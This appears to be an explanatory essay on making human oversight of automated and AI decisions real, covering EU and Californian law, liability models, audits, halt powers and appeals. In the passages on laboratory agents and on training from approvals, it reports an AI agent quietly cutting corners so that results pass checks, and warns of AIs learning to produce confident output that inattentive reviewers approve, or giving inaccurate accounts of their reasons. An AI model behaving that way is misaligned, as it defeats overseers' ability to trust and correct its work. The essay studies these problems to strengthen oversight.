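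The ruling closed that gap. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if lenders give it "a determining role". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on the factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

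In effect, the judges looked at real authority instead of formal authority. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores has mostly left the decision to the score, no matter who signs the letter. The same reasoning might apply to a clerk who approves nearly everything her employer's system proposes. But the case involved two separate companies, and a firm could argue that its clerks agree with the system because it is usually right.

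The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but says that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. An insurer with capable clerks could then automate its refusals and still meet the test. Customers would keep their right to human intervention, so the law would protect them mainly after the decision. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, EU governments agreed on their position in October and will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

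Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, including many systems for hiring and credit scoring. It requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Another article requires firms that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

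These requirements come close to the conditions for real oversight, except that Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review. It also generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

The rules also do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the EU's governments agreed on a new timetable in May 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. Even then, they probably would not apply to the invented insurer, because the Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not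 claims for water-damaged ceilings.

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own medical history, so an insurer that denied claims in batches, as Cigna reportedly did, would struggle to comply.

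This law changes what an insurer gains by removing the doctor, because a denial without one is unlawful. It does less to stop the insurer from rushing the doctor. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, cutting each review from ten minutes to one saves $22.50, and a regulator who checks only for signatures would not notice.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Wilson and colleagues quote the paper as saying that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency that ought to reject a faulty tool can adopt it by adding a reviewer, then blame the reviewer when the tool fails. Green wrote about governments, but companies face the same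 temptation.

One reply is that a firm can create the conditions for good oversight and test whether the oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to have expertise in the subject, a reward for careful scrutiny, and no personal benefit from approving the AI's output. A law could require a firm to show, using planted errors, that its reviewers catch a minimum share of mistakes, so the firm would gain nothing from inattentive approvals. People who give this reply accept much of Green's criticism, because they would let a firm rely on human review only with evidence that the review works. A firm whose reviewers fail the test would have to improve the tool or stop using it.

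### Who should pay for a mistake?

If an insurer had to pay for all the harm its errors cause, it would lose £9 per claim by dropping the reviewer in the example. It would also have a reason to give her enough time, since it would pay for whatever she missed. Even with full liability, the insurer would replace her if a better system prevented the same errors for less than £1 a claim, and customers would be no worse off.

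The harder problem is how to divide the cost of mistakes between the firm that uses an AI and the company that made it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make its AI and a user who decides how carefully to think before acting on its prediction, when a mistake would harm someone else. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes the user pay for all the harm. The manufacturer still has a reason to improve its product, because users will pay more for an AI that leaves them liable for less harm.

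The result changes if the user trusts the AI too much. Suppose a diagnostic AI errs in 2% of cases, each error causes £1,000 of harm, and the manufacturer could halve the error rate for £4 a case.

| Who pays for the harm | Error rate the hospital believes | What halving it is worth to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2% | £10, from a higher price |
| Hospital | 0.2% | £1, from a higher price |
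| Each pays half | 0.2% | £5.50, including £5 less liability |

The manufacturer makes the improvement in the first and last cases, but not when an overconfident hospital bears the whole cost. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability can encourage such improvements, but it doesn't always help, because misinformed users can also lead a manufacturer to invest too much. Sharing liability can also make the user think harder. In their model, the AI predicts the facts, such as whether a patient has cancer, and the user works out what to do about them. A more reliable diagnosis can make it more worthwhile to consider which treatment suits the patient.

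*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a user who can pay to check the AI before acting. Suppose an engineer earns £1,000 for approving a design, but approving a flawed one causes £10,000 of harm, and half of all designs are flawed. An AI assesses each design reliably 90% of the time and otherwise guesses. For £50, the engineer can run a check that exposes half of those guesses.

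If the engineer is liable and the AI rates the design as sound, the check is worth £200 to the engineer, because it has a 5% chance of exposing a guess, and going ahead on a guess would lose £4,000 on average. If the developer is liable, the engineer makes £1,000 by going ahead whatever the check reveals, so the check is worth nothing to the engineer except as a way to protect their reputation.

Making the user liable therefore encourages checking, while making the developer liable encourages better AI, whose quality users can't easily verify before they buy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should bear the cost only where their checking is essential. If the AI in the example were reliable 99% of the time, the check would be worth £20 and cost £50, so it would make sense to drop the check and hold the developer liable. But they also find that better technology can end checking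 while the checks are still worthwhile.

One possible compromise is that users who have checked properly escape liability and the developer pays. Courts would then need evidence of a proper check, which a record of someone clicking "approve" does not provide.

Both are theoretical models that treat the user as a single decision maker. In a company, a manager might allow two minutes per claim, and a clerk then has to decide in that time. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. An insurer uses a clerk this way if it hides the system's reasons from her, rewards her for speed and then disciplines her over a wrongful refusal.

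Personal liability for reviewers can therefore backfire. It gives the insurer a second reason to keep a powerless clerk, which is to have someone to blame, but no reason to give her more time. A better rule would hold the firm liable for harm from a decision, no matter who approved it. The firm could discipline a reviewer only for errors that she had the information, time and authority to prevent. The firm would also have to record who set her workload and who chose the system, so that responsibility doesn't fall only on the last person to handle the file.

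European law has moved only partly in this direction. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, which would have rewarded firms for claiming that a person was involved. The revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, including AI, liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for a ceiling.

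### Checks that fit the work

A person who approves every result can still miss a faulty method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. Only a review of the agent's steps revealed the shortcut, which could have given a wrong answer with different flies.

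In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. A person can quickly spot some serious errors this way, such as legs that don't alternate, but may miss labels that are all shifted by one video frame, because the graph still looks plausible. Such a shift can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, and an automated test is better at catching it.

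Mitchell and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their review of earlier research. They want companies to save human attention for decisions that need judgment, let software check the rest, and group related actions so people can review them together. Passi worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation. The laboratory study covers an unusual workplace, and nobody has tested the full set of remedies in an ordinary firm.

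The main options differ in what they catch and in how much a firm would save by dropping them.

| Practice | What it can catch | Main weakness | Saving if the firm drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing plans | A wrong goal or a risky method, before any harm | The agent may depart from the plan | Small, since one review covers many actions |
| Random audits | A rising error rate or a faulty method | Most individual errors get through | Small, since a sample can stay the same size as volume grows |
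| Power to halt | A failure that is spreading | Useless without an alarm and a fallback | Mostly the cost of reserve staff |
| Practice without AI | Fading skills | Slower work today | Immediate, while the harm appears later |
| Automated checks that people supervise | Frequent, recognisable errors | The checker may share the AI's blind spots | Small, since the checks are cheap |

Reviewing plans is a good use of people's attention, and programmers reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual commands. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The agent that substituted one fly for the group could have shown them a sound plan. A firm that relies on plans also has to compare some of them with what the agent did.

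Random audits can keep oversight real without delaying anyone. Suppose the invented insurer pays all 480 daily claims automatically, and a clerk then spends twenty minutes on each of 24 chosen at random. She will see only one error in twenty, so the audit does little for an individual customer, but it is much better at detecting a breakdown. If the insurer halts the system whenever she finds three or more errors in a day, a jump in the error rate from 2% to 20% has about an 89% chance of being caught on the first day. At the normal 2% rate, there would be about three false alarms a year. A rise from 2% to 3% could go unnoticed for months.

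The power to halt an agent is useful only if someone is willing to use it. Passi and Singh advise firms to decide in advance who may stop an agent, cancel its access to other systems, demand a rerun or contest a result. Someone whose bonus depends on the number of claims paid is a poor choice. Willingness to order a halt also depends on the fallback. With the system off, two clerks working at the old speed could settle only 48 of the day's 480 claims, so a manager would be tempted to leave a faulty system running.

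Halting an AI system is less disruptive if staff regularly practise working without it. Suppose ten former clerks who now work in other departments return one day a fortnight to settle claims by hand. Their practice takes about as much time as one full-time job. During a stoppage, the insurer could call in all ten and settle 288 claims a day instead of 48. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted work and enforcing breaks. Such practice is the easiest remedy to cut in a bad year, because its value is visible only when something fails.

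Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to make managers count such costs before they automate a role. Their protocol, from the AI research lab of the bank Santander, rejects automation that brings a net benefit of less than 15%. This would rule out most so-so automation, much as a tax on automated tasks would. The protocol then scores exposure to regulation and the loss of unwritten knowledge, resilience and trust, each from 0 to 1. If any score is 0.70 or more, a person stays involved. In one example, a UK loan-approval role scores about 0.85 for exposure to regulation, so the protocol lets AI do the work under human supervision. A legal mandate can thus affect a firm's decision before a regulator intervenes.

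The weights and thresholds come from experts at the lab, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues tested them on stylised roles. The protocol issues a warning when AI alone does tasks that take up 80% or more of the time in a process, unless a regulation requires a person at some point. This exception is worrying because a single required signature would switch off the warning even if the signer has no influence, which is the danger Green described. The protocol is also voluntary, so a manager who dislikes the result can change the weights.

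### Who checks the checker?

Automated checks can work much better than tired people, as the experiment with Claude Code's permission requests suggests, but someone still has to find out when they fail. Reviewers should examine a random sample of the claims the checker lets through, as well as those it blocks. If it blocks 50 of the day's 480 claims and people review only those, they will find false alarms but miss any errors among the other 430.

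The checker needs to be tested on cases with known answers, including kinds of error that its designers didn't expect. It also helps if the checker uses different evidence from the system it checks. If both use the same photographs and misinterpret the same stain, their agreement adds little assurance. Passi and Singh advise against relying on an agent's own account of its reasons, because these accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

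Firms also need to check the human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever the firm measures. If a manager rewards long reviews, some reviewers will leave the file open while they do something else.

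Careless approvals could also affect the AI. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count every approval as a success, the AI may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve. The approval rate would then rise as oversight got worse. To guard against this, a developer would have to compare approvals with an independent measure of whether the work was right.

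Mitchell and colleagues also discuss adding another AI to watch the reviewer, but then someone has to watch that AI too. The final check has to come from people who have their own evidence and don't benefit from a favourable answer. Inside a company, these could be auditors who report to the board instead of the department that runs the system. Passi and Singh want firms to secure access to a vendor's logs, and the right to an independent assessment, before they adopt an agent. A firm that waits until something goes wrong has to rely on the vendor to grant these voluntarily.

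Outside auditors may hesitate to criticise a client who can replace them. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself, or by secretly submitting test claims with known answers. If the insurer were fined for getting too many wrong, careless checking would cost it money even when no customer complained. The regulator, like the insurer, would have to keep its staff in practice at judging claims.

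### Decisions with no human in them

Some decisions are best made without a human. Passi and Singh mention airbags as a familiar case of delegated safety, and no driver could approve an airbag's deployment in time. Human review can also make decisions worse when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer. Obidzinski and Oytana cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that compared judges with an algorithm in deciding whether to jail or release defendants before trial. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by 42% without more crime.

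These figures come from a calculation on past cases, not from a court that let the algorithm decide. Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm left out. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, keeping the final decision with judges does a lot of harm, some of it to defendants who stay in jail needlessly. A rule that requires a person in every decision does not account for the harm to people like them.

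The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when the firm can measure whether decisions were right, the reviewer adds no information, and someone can correct a mistake cheaply. It also matters who pays for the mistake. An insurer that wrongly pays a £200 claim loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to improve the system. When it wrongly refuses a claim, the customer loses the money and the insurer keeps it. An insurer could reasonably approve small claims automatically but keep people involved in refusals.

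If nobody reviews a decision beforehand, people need a good way to challenge it afterwards. They have to know that a machine made the decision, and get reasons specific enough to answer. A borrower who is told only "Your score was too low" can't tell which record to correct. People also need a reviewer who can consider new evidence, has the authority to reverse the decision and doesn't just rerun the same system. If someone could be seriously harmed while waiting for an appeal, for example by losing payment for medical care, the decision should not take effect until the appeal is over.

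Such an appeal makes better use of a person's time than routine approval does, because the customer often provides information the system lacked. In the invented example, a plumber's letter might settle whether a pipe burst. If the system refused 48 of the 480 daily claims and a quarter of those customers appealed, one clerk could spend twenty minutes on each of the 12 appeals and finish in four hours.

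With appeals alone, the insurer still profits from most of its errors, because few people appeal. Suppose a fault makes the system refuse 400 valid claims of £1,000 each, and eight customers appeal and win. The insurer pays them £8,000 and keeps £392,000. If a successful appeal also obliged it to find and correct every refusal caused by the same fault, it would pay the full £400,000. It would then gain nothing by waiting for complaints, but someone outside the company would have to check that it had searched properly.
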